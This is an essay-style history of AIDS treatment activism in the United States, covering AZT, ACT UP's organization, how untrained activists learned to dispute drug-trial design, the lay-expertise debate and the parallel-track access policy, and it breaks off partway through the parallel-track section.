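# AIDS treatment activists as lay experts, and the split between ACT UP and the Treatment Action Group

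## AIDS, drug testing and the founding of ACT UP

AIDS treatment activism began in the United States in the mid-1980s, when patients and their supporters started pressing the government and drug companies to find treatments for AIDS and release them sooner. The best-known activist organization was the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), a direct-action group founded in New York in March 1987. Some members with little or no scientific training learned enough medicine to dispute the design of drug trials with the researchers who ran them, and won seats on the government committees that planned those trials. In January 1992, the core of the New York group's treatment committee left to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG). AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, has a similar division between people who work inside institutions and people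 who protest, so the AIDS case may be a precedent for it.

### The disease

AIDS is the late stage of infection with the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV). The virus binds to a molecule called CD4 on the surface of helper T cells, white blood cells that coordinate the immune response. HIV is a retrovirus, which means it carries its genes as RNA and has to copy them into DNA before an infected cell can produce new virus. The enzyme that does the copying, reverse transcriptase, became the first target for drugs. The sociologist Epstein (1996), in *Impure Science*, a history of AIDS research and activism, notes that scientists in the 1980s did not know quite how the virus destroyed the immune system, since they could find it in only a tiny fraction of T cells. But they could measure the damage with a CD4 count, the number of helper T cells in a cubic millimeter of blood, which is usually between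 about 500 and 1,500 in a healthy adult. As the count falls, infections that a healthy body controls become dangerous, and the deadliest of these in the 1980s was *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. Researchers also used the count to decide who could join a trial. *Zidovudine in asymptomatic human immunodeficiency virus infection* (1990), for example, describes one that took only people with counts under 500.

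An antibody test for HIV came into use in 1985. Doctors typically told people who tested positive to expect some years of outwardly normal health, but a diagnosis of AIDS itself left much less time. Of 5,833 New York City patients diagnosed before 1986, about 49 percent survived one year and 15 percent survived five, according to *Survival with the acquired immunodeficiency syndrome* (1987).

AIDS deaths rose every year. The national table *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group, through December 1999* gives 3,466 deaths among US adults and adolescents in 1984, 16,162 in 1987 and 31,335 in 1990. The first 50,000 cases accumulated between 1981 and 1987, and the next 50,000 by July 1989, according to *First 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*, from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks disease. In the CDC's *Mortality Attributable to HIV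 Infection/AIDS*, which covers the decade to 1990, nearly three quarters of those who died were between 25 and 44. Gay and bisexual men made up 59 percent of the deaths, and women and heterosexual men who injected drugs another 21 percent. Death rates were highest among Black Americans, at 29.3 per 100,000 people in 1990, compared with 8.7 among whites.

### How a drug reached patients

From 1938, US law required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress added a requirement to show that the drug worked. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the evidence. The National Academies' *Clinical Research and Drug Regulation* describes how regulators became cautious under these rules and generally thought it worse to approve a dangerous drug than to hold back a useful one.

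After laboratory and animal tests, researchers gave a new drug to a small group of people in a Phase I trial to look for toxic effects and find a workable dose. In Phase II, they tested whether the drug worked, in more patients and over a longer time. Phase III was larger still and compared the drug with existing treatment. The tests and the FDA's review together typically took six or eight years.

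By the 1980s the accepted way to show that a drug worked was a randomized trial, in which researchers assign each patient by chance to either the new drug or a control group. Differences in age or health tend to even out between the groups, so a difference in outcome is probably due to the drug. Where no treatment exists, the control group usually gets a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking which, so their hopes cannot affect the results. Entry criteria limit who may join, for instance by stage of illness or CD4 count. This makes the results easier to interpret but excludes some people who want the drug.

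Researchers hold that such a trial is ethical only while they are unsure which treatment is better. This condition is hard to apply because researchers don't test a drug without some reason to think it works. In Epstein's account, researchers saw a trial as an experiment, while many patients, who had a fatal disease, saw it as their only way to get a new drug. A placebo trial that measured survival could show whether a drug worked only if enough people in the placebo group died.

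The rules that protected trial subjects were a response to abuses in research. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service had left some 400 Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the course of the disease. After that and other scandals, Congress set up a commission in 1974 to write ethical principles for research, and the government began to require local boards to review every federally funded study on people. The National Academies point out that this system treated joining a trial as a sacrifice, from which vulnerable people needed protection. Many people with AIDS, however, wanted to join trials despite the risk.

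The FDA judged trials, but other bodies funded and ran them. Within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded medical research, the National Cancer Institute did early laboratory work on AIDS drugs. Another institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), under Anthony Fauci, took charge of testing them in patients, although it had never organized trials on that scale. In 1986 NIAID began to set up a network of 14 research centers with $100 million in federal money. Fauci promised that 1,000 patients would be in its trials by the start of 1987, but by April there were 350. That year he replaced the program with the AIDS Clinical Trials Group (ACTG), a network of researchers, mostly at universities, who designed and ran the publicly funded trials. Patients angry about the pace of AIDS research therefore had at least two targets in the government: the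 FDA, which could keep a drug off the market, and NIAID, whose network determined which drugs got a publicly funded trial.

### AZT

The first AIDS drug passed through this system unusually fast. A researcher in Detroit had synthesized azidothymidine (AZT) in the early 1960s as a cancer treatment, but it had failed. In late 1984 Samuel Broder of the National Cancer Institute asked drug companies to send him anything that might stop a retrovirus. Burroughs Wellcome, the US subsidiary of a British firm, sent ten compounds, and in February 1985 Broder's laboratory found that one of them, AZT, blocked HIV in the test tube. AZT resembles one of the building blocks of DNA, so reverse transcriptase inserts it into the DNA chain it is assembling. Nothing more can attach to the chain, and the copying stops.

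A six-week Phase I trial of AZT in 19 patients gave encouraging results, and a Phase II trial followed in 1986. *The efficacy of azidothymidine (AZT) in the treatment of patients with AIDS* (1987) describes the second trial, which enrolled 282 people who had either had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia or had advanced symptoms just short of an AIDS diagnosis. They were randomly assigned, 145 to AZT and 137 to a placebo, and each was to be followed for 24 weeks. By September 1986, 19 people in the placebo group had died, compared with one in the AZT group, and an independent board monitoring the data concluded that it would be unethical to keep anyone on the placebo.

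Chance is not a plausible explanation for so large a difference. But the trial did not show how long the benefit would last. Only 27 patients had completed 24 weeks when it stopped, and among those with AIDS, CD4 counts had risen on AZT and then dropped back to their starting level after 12 weeks. The drug was also toxic. About a quarter of those on it developed anemia, and a fifth needed blood transfusions. The chair of the FDA's advisory panel cast the only vote against approval, and the panel's members worried that doctors would prescribe AZT to healthier people, for whom there were no data.

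The FDA approved AZT on March 19, 1987, according to its *HIV/AIDS Historical Time Line*. The approval came without a Phase III trial, just over two years after the test-tube result. Burroughs Wellcome set a price of $8,000 to $10,000 per patient per year. CFR Education, the Council on Foreign Relations' teaching site, puts the cost at about $9,000, or more than $21,000 adjusted for inflation. Congress authorized $30 million in emergency funding for states to buy the drug for low-income patients, according to the FDA (2018).

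Some patients in this trial had pooled their pills with other participants so that everyone would get at least some AZT. In Miami, patients opened the capsules and tasted them to tell which they had, since AZT was bitter and the placebo sweet. The company then made the placebo bitter as well, and patients reportedly took their pills to chemists for analysis. Researchers replied that their blood tests had found the real drug in few people in placebo groups.

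Mathilde Krim, a cancer researcher who co-chaired the American Foundation for AIDS Research, called the trial "an insult to morality." She argued that researchers could compare treated patients with the medical records of similar patients from earlier years. Douglas Richman, one of the AZT investigators, defended the placebo group. AZT made no difference to the rate of new infections for the first six weeks, and its effect on survival took longer to appear. Without a placebo group, he said, researchers would probably have concluded that AZT was toxic and ineffective, and abandoned it.

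### Buyers clubs and newsletters

Many patients did not wait for approved drugs. In early 1985 people with AIDS learned that ribavirin, an antiviral drug in early testing, cost two dollars a box in pharmacies in Mexican border towns, and couriers were soon carrying it past US customs. The trade became organized through buyers clubs, which operated in a legal gray zone. They imported or bought unapproved drugs in bulk and sold them cheaply to patients, along with information about how to use them. By October 1987 there were ten clubs in the United States, one in Vancouver and one in London. The FDA mostly left the clubs alone. In July 1988 its commissioner, Frank Young, announced that patients could import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. Epstein reports that the decision "stunned" many researchers.

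The researchers had reason to worry. Suramin, another early candidate, had also blocked the virus in the test tube, but in patients it appeared to cause adrenal failure and may have hastened some deaths. The investigators cited it as an example of the harmful drugs that trials keep from the public.

Martin Delaney, a San Francisco business consultant who had smuggled ribavirin himself, had once taken an experimental hepatitis drug in a trial. It cured him but permanently damaged the nerves in his feet, and the researchers ended the trial because the drug was too toxic. Delaney thought the cure was worth the damage and that the choice should be the patient's. In October 1985 he announced the opening of Project Inform, a group intended to study the unapproved drugs people were already taking. It later gave patients treatment information and lobbied for access to drugs.

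John James, a former computer programmer, produced *AIDS Treatment News*, also in San Francisco. The newsletter reported on experimental drugs and criticized the way the government tested them, and within a year it had a circulation of 3,500, with doctors among its readers. In May 1986, ten months before AZT's approval, James told readers that an effective treatment already existed and that their doctors might be able to get it in about two years. If deaths doubled every year, he reasoned, three quarters of all the deaths up to that point would have happened during the wait. The arithmetic is right, since with annual doubling the latest year accounts for about half of the total and the year before it for a quarter. His assumptions were weaker, because deaths had doubled between 1984 and 1985 but rose by about 35 percent in 1987, and AZT turned out to delay death rather than prevent it. Still,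 his point that delaying a treatment leads to more deaths did not depend on the exact fraction, and it became central to the activists' case. James also urged activists to study treatment research themselves instead of relying on experts to interpret it.

### Why gay communities could organize

AIDS also killed people who injected drugs and people with hemophilia, but neither group produced a movement on the same scale. Epstein gives several reasons why gay men and lesbians did. They already had organizations, newspapers and meeting places to build on from the gay rights campaigns of the 1970s. The white, middle-class men who dominated these communities had more money and political influence than most oppressed groups have. Many were professionals, including doctors, nurses and scientists who could explain research to the others.

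They had also challenged the medical profession before. Gay activists had got homosexuality removed from the official list of psychiatric illnesses, and many of the women who joined the AIDS movement came from the feminist health movement, which taught patients to question doctors and make their own decisions. People with AIDS were also able to campaign because the disease struck people in their twenties and thirties and often left them reasonably healthy for years.

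These advantages were unevenly spread among people dying of AIDS. Epstein cites a survey of 413 members of ACT UP/New York in which 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white, 35 percent had done some postgraduate study, and most did not have HIV.

### ACT UP

Larry Kramer, a playwright, had warned about AIDS since the start of the epidemic. In 1981 he invited more than 80 men to his apartment to hear a doctor speak about the new disease, and they gave $6,635 for research. The New York City AIDS Memorial's *HIV/AIDS Timeline* calls this essentially the only new money raised to fight the epidemic in the rest of that year. He then helped found Gay Men's Health Crisis, an AIDS service organization. On March 10, 1987, in a speech at the Lesbian and Gay Community Center in Manhattan, he called for a new group to take political action. About 300 people came to the founding meeting two days later,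 according to ACT UP's own chronology. On March 24, five days after AZT was approved, the group held its first demonstration on Wall Street, where a main target was Burroughs Wellcome and its prices.

Autonomous chapters followed in other cities. New York's was the largest, with a budget of $300,000 by the end of 1988. It met every Monday at seven in the evening, often until eleven, and anyone could come. A member recalled in the magazine POZ that stockbrokers in suits stood next to carpenters in flannel. At the group's peak, a meeting could draw 900 people, and for a time in 1990 and 1991 it had to move to a larger hall.

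Members elected two facilitators for six-month terms to run the meeting under a loose version of standard parliamentary rules, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *ACT UP Meetings*. A Coordinating Committee drew up the agenda, which members often changed at the meeting. The committee had a treasurer, an administrator, two at-large members and one representative from each of the other committees, according to Fight Back's *Glossary of Terms*.

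In ACT UP's New York chapter, power lay with "the floor," meaning whoever was in the room. A participant quoted in MEAction's *How was ACT UP organized?* recalls that every demonstration, press release and expense above a few thousand dollars went to a majority vote, and that few votes were close. Chapters in many other cities worked by consensus. In New York, the bylaws that ACT UP (2023) adopted still make the floor of the Monday meeting the group's only source of authority.

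Members could also act without approval from the general meeting. They formed affinity groups, whose members planned their own protests and looked after one another. Ordower, in *ACT UP Was a Vanguard Organization*, considers these groups the core of ACT UP because they let it grow and use many tactics at once. One of them, the Delta Queens, started with members who had traveled together to protest at the 1988 Republican convention in New Orleans.

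Committees did the detailed work between the Monday meetings. The Treatment and Data Committee studied AIDS drugs and drug trials. Its members could spend months on the design of a single trial, but before they could call a demonstration about it in ACT UP's name, they had to win a vote at a meeting where most people had not read the documents.

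## How activists without scientific training learned to argue about drug trials

Few members of the Treatment and Data Committee had any scientific training. The main exception was Iris Long, a retired pharmaceutical chemist who joined ACT UP in 1987. Fight Back describes her as the only scientist in the group who had studied drugs and knew how drug companies worked. Her doctoral research was on nucleosides, the class of compounds that AZT imitates. She was older than most members, heterosexual and married, and had not known any gay people before she joined.

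Long first heard of AIDS at a lecture on skin diseases, before the disease had a name, according to POZ's *Iris Long*. Drug companies and hospitals did not take volunteers for treatment research, so she approached AIDS organizations. At ACT UP she offered to teach anyone who wanted to help find treatments. Peter Staley, a prominent New York activist, wrote in a tribute reprinted by POZ that the committee would not have existed without her. After she died in April 2026, aged 92, Gay City News repeated Fauci's description of her as the activists' "scientific North Star."

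### Learning the science

Most of the committee's leading members were well educated but knew little science. Jim Eigo recalled in the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Jim Eigo Interview* (2004) that he had been the playwright for a theater company whose pieces drew on Kafka and *Hamlet*. Mark Harrington had studied German critical theory at Harvard and was writing scripts for a film company when he discovered ACT UP. He told Epstein that his only scientific background was reading his father's copies of *Scientific American*, though he thought this had kept him from finding science intimidating. He stayed up one night listing every word he needed to understand. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary, which went out to ACT UP's members.

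Activists often learned in the opposite order from medical students. They started with the protocol of a particular trial, which sets out who may join, what they will take and what the researchers will measure. To judge the protocol, they had to learn how the drug was supposed to act, and therefore how HIV copies itself and damages the immune system. They also had to learn how companies, regulators and advisory committees decided what happened to a drug. G'dali Braverman, a San Francisco activist, called this method "ass-backwards." It suited people who were short of time, since they learned virology as they needed it. Activists also attended scientific conferences and got help from sympathetic doctors and researchers.

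At Brenda Lein's first meeting of ACT UP's treatment committee in San Francisco, members used so many acronyms that she thought she would never understand them. One member gave her a stack of papers, about a foot high, on a single protein that stimulates the production of white blood cells. At first she did not understand a word. After reading the stack about ten times, she decided that medicine was a subculture like surfing, with jargon that anyone could learn with enough exposure.

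Treatment groups also tried to teach patients in general. In October 1987 Project Inform gave its readers a list of questions to ask about any new treatment: who had done the research, where it had been published, how many people it covered, what the researchers had compared them with, and whether there was a plausible account of how the drug worked. Epstein was surprised at how conventional this advice was, since scientists use the same tests and the list did not warn readers that good work sometimes fails to get into the leading journals. By 1988 some patient groups knew more about AIDS treatment than the average doctor. The director of a New York buyers club, who had trained as an opera singer, said doctors were calling him ten times a day for advice.

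### The FDA protest and the Lasagna hearing

Activists first used this knowledge against the FDA. ACT UP/New York produced a 35-page handbook explaining drug approval to the members who would protest at the agency's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, on October 11, 1988. More than a thousand people came, some carrying mock tombstones, and the police arrested 200 of them. David Barr, a lawyer in ACT UP/New York, said the protest "was theater and we knew it was theater." Two weeks later a much smaller group met FDA officials. Barr recalled that they chose about five issues, which by then they knew well, rather than trying to go through forty demands.

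Early in 1989 activists testified before a government committee reviewing the procedures for cancer and AIDS drugs, chaired by Louis Lasagna of Tufts University, an authority on clinical trials. He later contrasted them with a well-dressed woman dying of breast cancer, who spoke in moderate tones about the need for new therapies. He recalled about fifty AIDS activists, "almost proud of looking bizarre," who dangled their watches to show that time was running out. But he also said that the New Yorkers must have read everything he had ever written, and that they "quoted whatever served their purpose." This was partly a criticism of how they picked their evidence, but they had to know his work to do so. Harrington remembered euphoria afterward, along with a sense of lost innocence, because the activists would now share responsibility for what happened.

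By this time activists were shifting their attention from the FDA to NIAID and its trials. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, gives two reasons: they were increasingly worried about the ethics of the trials, and they had realized that faster approval was not much use if there were few drugs to approve. Demonstrations could get officials' attention but were a poor way to explain what was wrong with a particular entry rule.

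### How activists became credible

Activists needed what Epstein calls credibility, the capacity to win support for a claim, get it accepted as authoritative knowledge and come across as someone who can speak for science. Scientists usually get it from their degrees, posts and track records. Epstein identifies four tactics that activists used instead.

Epstein considers learning the language of medicine the activists' most crucial tactic. Lein had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and she could see researchers dismissing her as a street activist when she walked into a meeting. Once she showed that she knew the subject, they usually responded to her points, however reluctantly. Scientists are supposed to judge an argument on its merits, whoever makes it, and Epstein thinks this norm made it hard for them to dismiss an activist who argued in scientific terms.

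Activists also presented themselves as the organized voice of people with AIDS, especially those who might join a trial. But Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist, later said she had never represented people with AIDS, only activists, who were a subset of them. Donald Abrams, a gay researcher in the same city, asked what right the activists had to speak for a community he also belonged to. The activists still convinced researchers that they spoke for patients in general and could bring out hundreds or thousands of demonstrators to support a request. Researchers who wanted patients to join their trials and follow the rules had to deal with them. The activists wanted the trials to go ahead too, so each side depended on the other.

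Activists also combined moral arguments with methodological ones. The best example is their campaign to make trial populations more diverse. A 1989 *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Epstein cites, found that Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of adult AIDS patients in the United States but only 20 percent of the subjects in ACTG trials. People who injected drugs were 28 percent of patients and 11 percent of subjects. Until 1986, researchers routinely barred women of childbearing age from trials for fear of harming a fetus or being sued, and many protocols continued to exclude them afterward.

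Activists said that excluding some kinds of people from trials was unfair, because a trial could be a patient's only way to get a promising drug. They also said it was bad science, because doctors would prescribe the drug to kinds of people it had not been tested on.

The scientific argument was weaker than the moral one in some respects. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, pointed out that patients differ in many ways, and that there was no reason to assume in advance that race and sex were the differences that would change a drug's effects. Enrolling diverse patients also reveals a difference between groups only if each group is large enough to analyze. In 1991 a trial in veterans' hospitals appeared to show that AZT worked differently in white and minority patients, but it had too few Black and Latino subjects to study separately, so the investigators had combined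 them. Later analyses of earlier trials found no difference by race.

The campaign succeeded anyway. The white share of new subjects in ACTG trials fell from 82 percent in the 1988 fiscal year to 56 percent in 1994, and the ratio of men to women fell from about thirteen to one to about five to one. Epstein gives activists part of the credit. But opening the trials did not guarantee that people would want to join them, since many Black Americans remembered the Tuskegee study and distrusted medical research.

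### Pragmatic and fastidious trials

Activists also gained credibility by taking sides in disputes that researchers were already having. The most important was about what a trial is for. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had distinguished between "pragmatic" and "fastidious" views. On the pragmatic view, a trial should help doctors decide how to treat their patients, so it should include the same mixture of people that doctors see, with all their complications. Researchers with a fastidious view fear that this will give a messy answer. They prefer to study patients who are as alike as possible, so they can be more confident the drug caused any difference in outcome. Robert Levine, an ethicist at Yale, described the distinction in a 1986 book, and two years later John James discussed it in *AIDS Treatment News*.

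Activists had been running into the fastidious view without having a name for it. Terry Sutton, in San Francisco, was going blind from a cytomegalovirus (CMV) infection of the retina, which was common in people with AIDS. He wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight, but the protocol excluded anyone who had already taken another drug for the condition, and Sutton had taken one without success. The researchers were worried about bias, because people whose first treatment has failed may, for example, be sicker than others or still feel its effects. As patients saw it, though, the rule penalized them for seeking treatment early. Sutton's roommate had decided against early treatment so that he would stay eligible for the best trial when it came. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said in 1989, shortly before he died.

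Random assignment addresses much of the researchers' worry because it tends to spread people who have taken an earlier drug, or who have unusual blood tests, evenly between the groups. David Byar, a senior biostatistician at the National Cancer Institute, therefore argued that subjects in a properly randomized trial could take other medicines, such as drugs to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. He also wanted researchers to admit people with abnormal test results. Doctors would give these patients the drug if it worked, so it was important to know whether they could tolerate it.

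When a trial admits a wider range of patients, their health varies more for reasons unrelated to the drug, so researchers may need a larger trial to detect its effect. Paul Volberding, who led the main trial of AZT in people without symptoms, described the choice of entry rules as a trade-off. Strict rules make a trial more efficient, but its results may not apply to many patients.

Activists replied that strict entry rules often defeated their own purpose, partly because they could leave a trial without enough subjects. A trial with too few people may give no clear answer, even if its subjects are well matched. Eigo told a meeting of trial specialists in 1990 that researchers at one New York site had screened 150 people with AIDS for trials of the antiviral drug ddI and found three who were eligible. Harrington gave the example of a worthwhile trial that was filling at a "snail's pace" because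 everyone in it had to test positive for a viral protein that was hard to detect.

Strict rules also gave patients a reason to lie. Some concealed their medical history to get into a trial, and others secretly took forbidden drugs during it. The records of such a trial are wrong, even though they appear to show that patients followed the rules. For example, if a drug reduces deaths during a trial from 20 percent to 10 percent, but a third of the placebo group secretly takes it, about 17 percent of that group will die. The apparent benefit then shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 7, and the researchers would need roughly twice as many patients to detect it as reliably.

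It is not clear how often participants shared drugs. Blood tests had found little sharing of AZT, and Volberding and his colleagues noted that any sharing would have made the drug look less effective than it was, so it could not explain the benefit they found. This is a good defense of a trial that finds a benefit, but not of one that finds none, since secret use could have hidden a real effect. The activists' evidence on recruitment was therefore stronger than their evidence on cheating. Roland replied that research on people is always messy, and that it is better to know where the problems are.

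Sometimes an activist could get a protocol changed for one patient. Rebecca Smith, of ACT UP/New York, helped a man who believed AZT was controlling his dementia and who also wanted an experimental drug to prevent blindness from CMV. His doctor told him he would have to give up AZT to join the trial. Smith said he was being asked to choose between his vision and his sanity. With her support, he asked whether there was a medical reason not to take both drugs and whether anyone had studied them together. He eventually joined a new study that alternated the two.

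The activists' most useful allies were statisticians. At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, Susan Ellenberg, NIAID's chief biostatistician for the ACTG trials, went to find a report on AIDS research that ACT UP/New York was handing out. She saw a group of men with muscle shirts, earrings and "funny hair" and almost didn't dare approach them. Many of her notes in the margins recorded her dismay at what the activists had failed to understand, but in other places she was surprised that NIAID was not already doing what they suggested. She took the report to a working group of government statisticians, who argued about it excitedly, and she then invited activists to join the group. Smith said the statisticians had been trying to make many of the same points for years.

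At a public forum in 1990, Abrams still worried that researchers might "never be able to study anything again to see if it works." But in October of that year, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles that endorsed much of the activists' program. In one, Byar and other statisticians called for broader entry rules and for patients to help plan trials. In the other, Thomas Merigan, an ACTG researcher at Stanford, made similar recommendations and praised the new partnership with patients. Few of the ideas were new, and many were already standard in cancer trials. Byar said colleagues told him they had already known all this, but that if so, they had not been using it. On this issue, activists helped one group of experts win an argument with another rather than inventing a better method.

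They also learned from the statisticians. In 1988 ACT UP had called it unethical to give a placebo to anyone seriously ill. One alternative, which Krim had proposed for AZT, was to compare treated patients with the records of earlier patients. An FDA official, Bruce Burlington, explained that such comparisons were unreliable because diagnosis and care were improving so quickly that people with AIDS now lived longer than earlier patients had, whatever new drug they took. By 1991 Eigo accepted that a short placebo trial was sometimes the quickest way to answer an important question. Several leading activists later came to favor stricter trials in general.

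In 1989 Project Inform tested the limits of the pragmatic approach by running its own study of Compound Q, a drug made from a Chinese cucumber, in 42 people in three cities. The study had no placebo group, and some participants were taking other drugs. Martin Delaney called it a "real-world laboratory." Two participants went into comas. Volberding, who was directing the official trial, said that it did not take a genius to hand out drugs. Byar's defense of messy trials did not apply to this study, because it depended on a randomized comparison group. Delaney reported cautiously optimistic results but admitted that finding answers took much longer than he had thought.

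### What researchers said about the activists

Fauci told Epstein in 1994 that some activists had "no idea what the hell they're talking about," while others were brilliant, more so than some of the scientists. Douglas Richman, the AZT investigator, remembered Harrington giving a lecture on CMV at his first meeting with ACTG researchers. Richman said the lecture was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but that Harrington had since become a sophisticated and important contributor.

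John Phair, a former chair of the ACTG's executive committee, thought the best activists knew as much as many physicians did, though only "in this limited area." Robert Gallo, one of the discoverers of HIV, called their knowledge "unbelievably high" and sometimes frightening. Epstein warns against taking such praise entirely at face value, since these men had reasons to stay on good terms with the activists. Richman's story is more convincing because it is partly unflattering, describing a real mistake as well as the improvement that followed.

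Researchers also valued activists for knowing what patients would put up with. Fauci thought they probably had a better sense than the investigators of what would make a trial workable. Richman was less impressed. He said that researchers were not "completely out to lunch," and that the nurses at the study centers spent all their time with patients and heard what they disliked about each protocol. But according to Epstein, many researchers saw patients who broke the rules as bad subjects. Smith thought these patients had usually not been convinced that the rules made sense.

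### Why activists could influence drug trials

The activists' success depended heavily on the kind of research they chose. Medicine is more open to outside scrutiny than most sciences, and a drug trial needs patients to join it and keep taking the right pills, often for months or years. This gave activists some bargaining power, and it meant they knew something useful about trials from their own or their friends' experience. It also helped that the experts disagreed about method and that the activists mastered the technical details.

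The researchers' failure to solve the problem of AIDS as quickly as the public expected also weakened their position and made people more willing to listen to outsiders. Fauci later said that he had wanted activists in NIAID's programs partly to get a feel for what the public would accept, and they eventually won committee seats there.

Where these conditions were missing, laypeople had less influence. Some activists doubted that HIV caused AIDS, but scientists largely ignored the question until Peter Duesberg, a well-known molecular biologist, took it up. Even then, laypeople did much more to publicize the dispute than to settle it. Activists also had difficulty with laboratory research. In 1992 Harrington and another activist, Gregg Gonsalves, acknowledged that their claim to expertise on trials came from experience, and that most activists could not make the same claim about basic science.

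### Is there such a thing as a lay expert?

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans objected to the term "lay expertise" in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002). They argued that a layperson is by definition not an expert, and that people with specialist knowledge are experts even if they lack credentials. They distinguished interactional expertise, which is enough to hold an informed conversation with specialists, from contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the field's work. One of their main examples was a group of sheep farmers in northern England after the Chernobyl disaster. The farmers knew things about their land and animals that government scientists needed to deal with the fallout, but the scientists did not listen.

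Collins and Evans accepted that small groups like these activists belonged in technical discussions, but argued that this did not mean the general public did too. In their view, citizens have political rights over how a society uses science, but these rights do not make them competent to judge a technical question.

By these definitions, Lein gained interactional expertise from her stack of papers. The best evidence that activists also had contributory expertise is the testing of inhaled pentamidine, a drug to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia. NIAID's researchers rated it a high priority in February 1987 but did not start recruiting patients until June 1988. Meanwhile, activists asked Fauci to recommend the drug, and he refused because there were no data. The Community Research Initiative, a New York group in which people with AIDS helped choose and design the trials, tested it instead, as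 did a network of San Francisco doctors. In 1989 the FDA approved the treatment, its first drug approval based solely on data from community-based research. But trained physicians were central to both projects, so the result does not show what activists could have done alone.

Two well-known replies to Collins and Evans came out in 2003. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and government, argued that expertise depends partly on institutions, which decide whom to recognize as an expert and do so differently across countries and periods. She added that public participation is also a way to hold experts accountable. Collins and Evans had used Brian Wynne's research on the sheep farmers, and Wynne replied that they took the question at issue for granted. Experts often define the problem before anyone else has a say, and other people may reasonably want to dispute that definition.

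The AIDS case partly supports both sides. Harrington's good cause did not make his first lecture on CMV any more accurate. But he told a 1989 conference on trial methods that researchers usually discuss how to answer a question and forget to ask who chose it. Patients know which results would help them decide on a treatment, even if they have no special insight into how to calculate them.

Expertise could also distance activists from the people they spoke for. Phair said that activists had given researchers "tremendous insight" into which trials were feasible, but that some had become so sophisticated that they forgot a trial might not appeal to patients. Within ACT UP, a gap opened between the experts and other members. Roland, who went on to medical school, thought she could do good work only if some people around her did not know what she knew.

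## Parallel track, a drug access policy that activists designed

Parallel track is the clearest case of activists designing a government policy as well as criticizing one. The program let patients who could not join the trial of an experimental drug get the drug while the trial went on. Jim Eigo of the Treatment and Data Committee presented the idea to NIAID in April 1988. In its first large test, with the antiviral drug ddI, about ten times as many patients got the drug through early release as joined the trials.

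### The demands at the FDA

The October 1988 protest at FDA headquarters was ACT UP's first national action, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. The protesters wanted patients to have a drug as soon as it passed a Phase I trial, if it was safe and there was a theoretical reason to think it worked. According to Epstein, they also wanted the FDA to declare placebo trials unethical, refuse any trial that kept participants from taking drugs to prevent infections, and open trials to all the groups with AIDS. They wanted private insurers and Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, to pay for experimental treatment.

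The FDA already had a way to release unapproved drugs. Under a 1987 rule called the treatment IND (for "investigational new drug"), a company could supply a drug to patients who had a serious disease and no good alternative, if there was evidence that the drug "may be effective." Activists complained that officials read those words too strictly. *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS* (Nichols, 1991) reports that activists thought the rule usually covered only the months between the end of a drug's trials and its approval.

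### Would access empty the trials?

Ellen Cooper of the FDA argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that early, widespread access to new drugs would "slow or even halt" the trials that show which treatments work. If doctors could prescribe a new drug, patients would have little reason to join a randomized trial and risk not getting it. Cooper sympathized with patients who wanted a drug at once, but thought the interests of everyone who would later need a proven treatment had to come first.

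Doctors had been badly wrong about unproven drugs before. In the early 1970s, specialists considered a drug called IUDR the best treatment for herpes encephalitis, a deadly brain infection, and gave it to more than 70 patients under an early-release program. Some specialists thought a placebo trial would be unethical. When other researchers ran one anyway, 9 of the 12 patients on IUDR showed signs of serious poisoning, and the drug killed an estimated three to five.

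Martin Delaney of Project Inform answered Cooper at a 1988 meeting of infectious disease specialists, with Fauci in the audience. He called it "morally offensive" to use access to treatment to force people into studies. He also argued that the restrictions were already ruining the research. Study centers were reporting bribes to get into trials and patients dropping out when they found they were on placebo, in addition to lying, secret drug use and pill sharing. He said that if patients could get the drug elsewhere, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

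Cooper and Delaney could both have been right, because wider access might leave a trial with fewer but more reliable participants. Delaney's argument probably carried more weight with researchers than an appeal to patients' rights alone would have, since it concerned the quality of their data.

### Eigo's proposal

Eigo wanted a drug to become available at the start of Phase II, but only to people who were ineligible for the trials and had no reasonable alternative treatment. This was narrower than the demand at the FDA protest, and it partly met Cooper's objection, because in principle nobody eligible for a trial could get the drug without joining it.

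By August 1989 a wide range of AIDS organizations had signed a statement that set out the details. Levi (1991), in *Unproven AIDS Therapies*, a history of the ddI decision based mainly on interviews with the participants, reproduces its list of who should qualify:

- people whose condition had no standard treatment, who could not tolerate that treatment or for whom it was failing
- people who had to keep taking a medicine that the trial did not allow
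- people who lived too far from a trial or were too sick to take part in one

A drug would need a tolerably safe dose and some preliminary evidence that it worked. Statisticians pointed out that this is not much evidence. Suppose 20 people take a drug in a Phase I trial and none has a serious reaction. The true rate of serious reactions could still be as high as 17 percent, since at that rate about one in 40 such trials would show none by chance.

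The activists disagreed about the limits. Some thought that even people who qualified for a trial should be free to take the drug outside it. Neil Schram, who chaired the AIDS task force of a gay and lesbian doctors' group, replied that patients could not choose sensibly among untested drugs because nobody had the information they would need.

### Montreal and Fauci's change of mind

At first Fauci, like most researchers, believed that early access must not compete with trials. He talked regularly with Eigo, Delaney and Mark Harrington, and by early 1989 he was conceding some of their points in print. Levi reports that Fauci changed his mind about early access because the activists convinced him that it need not harm a trial if it was limited to people who could not join, and because NIAID was increasingly worried that patients were breaking the rules of its trials.

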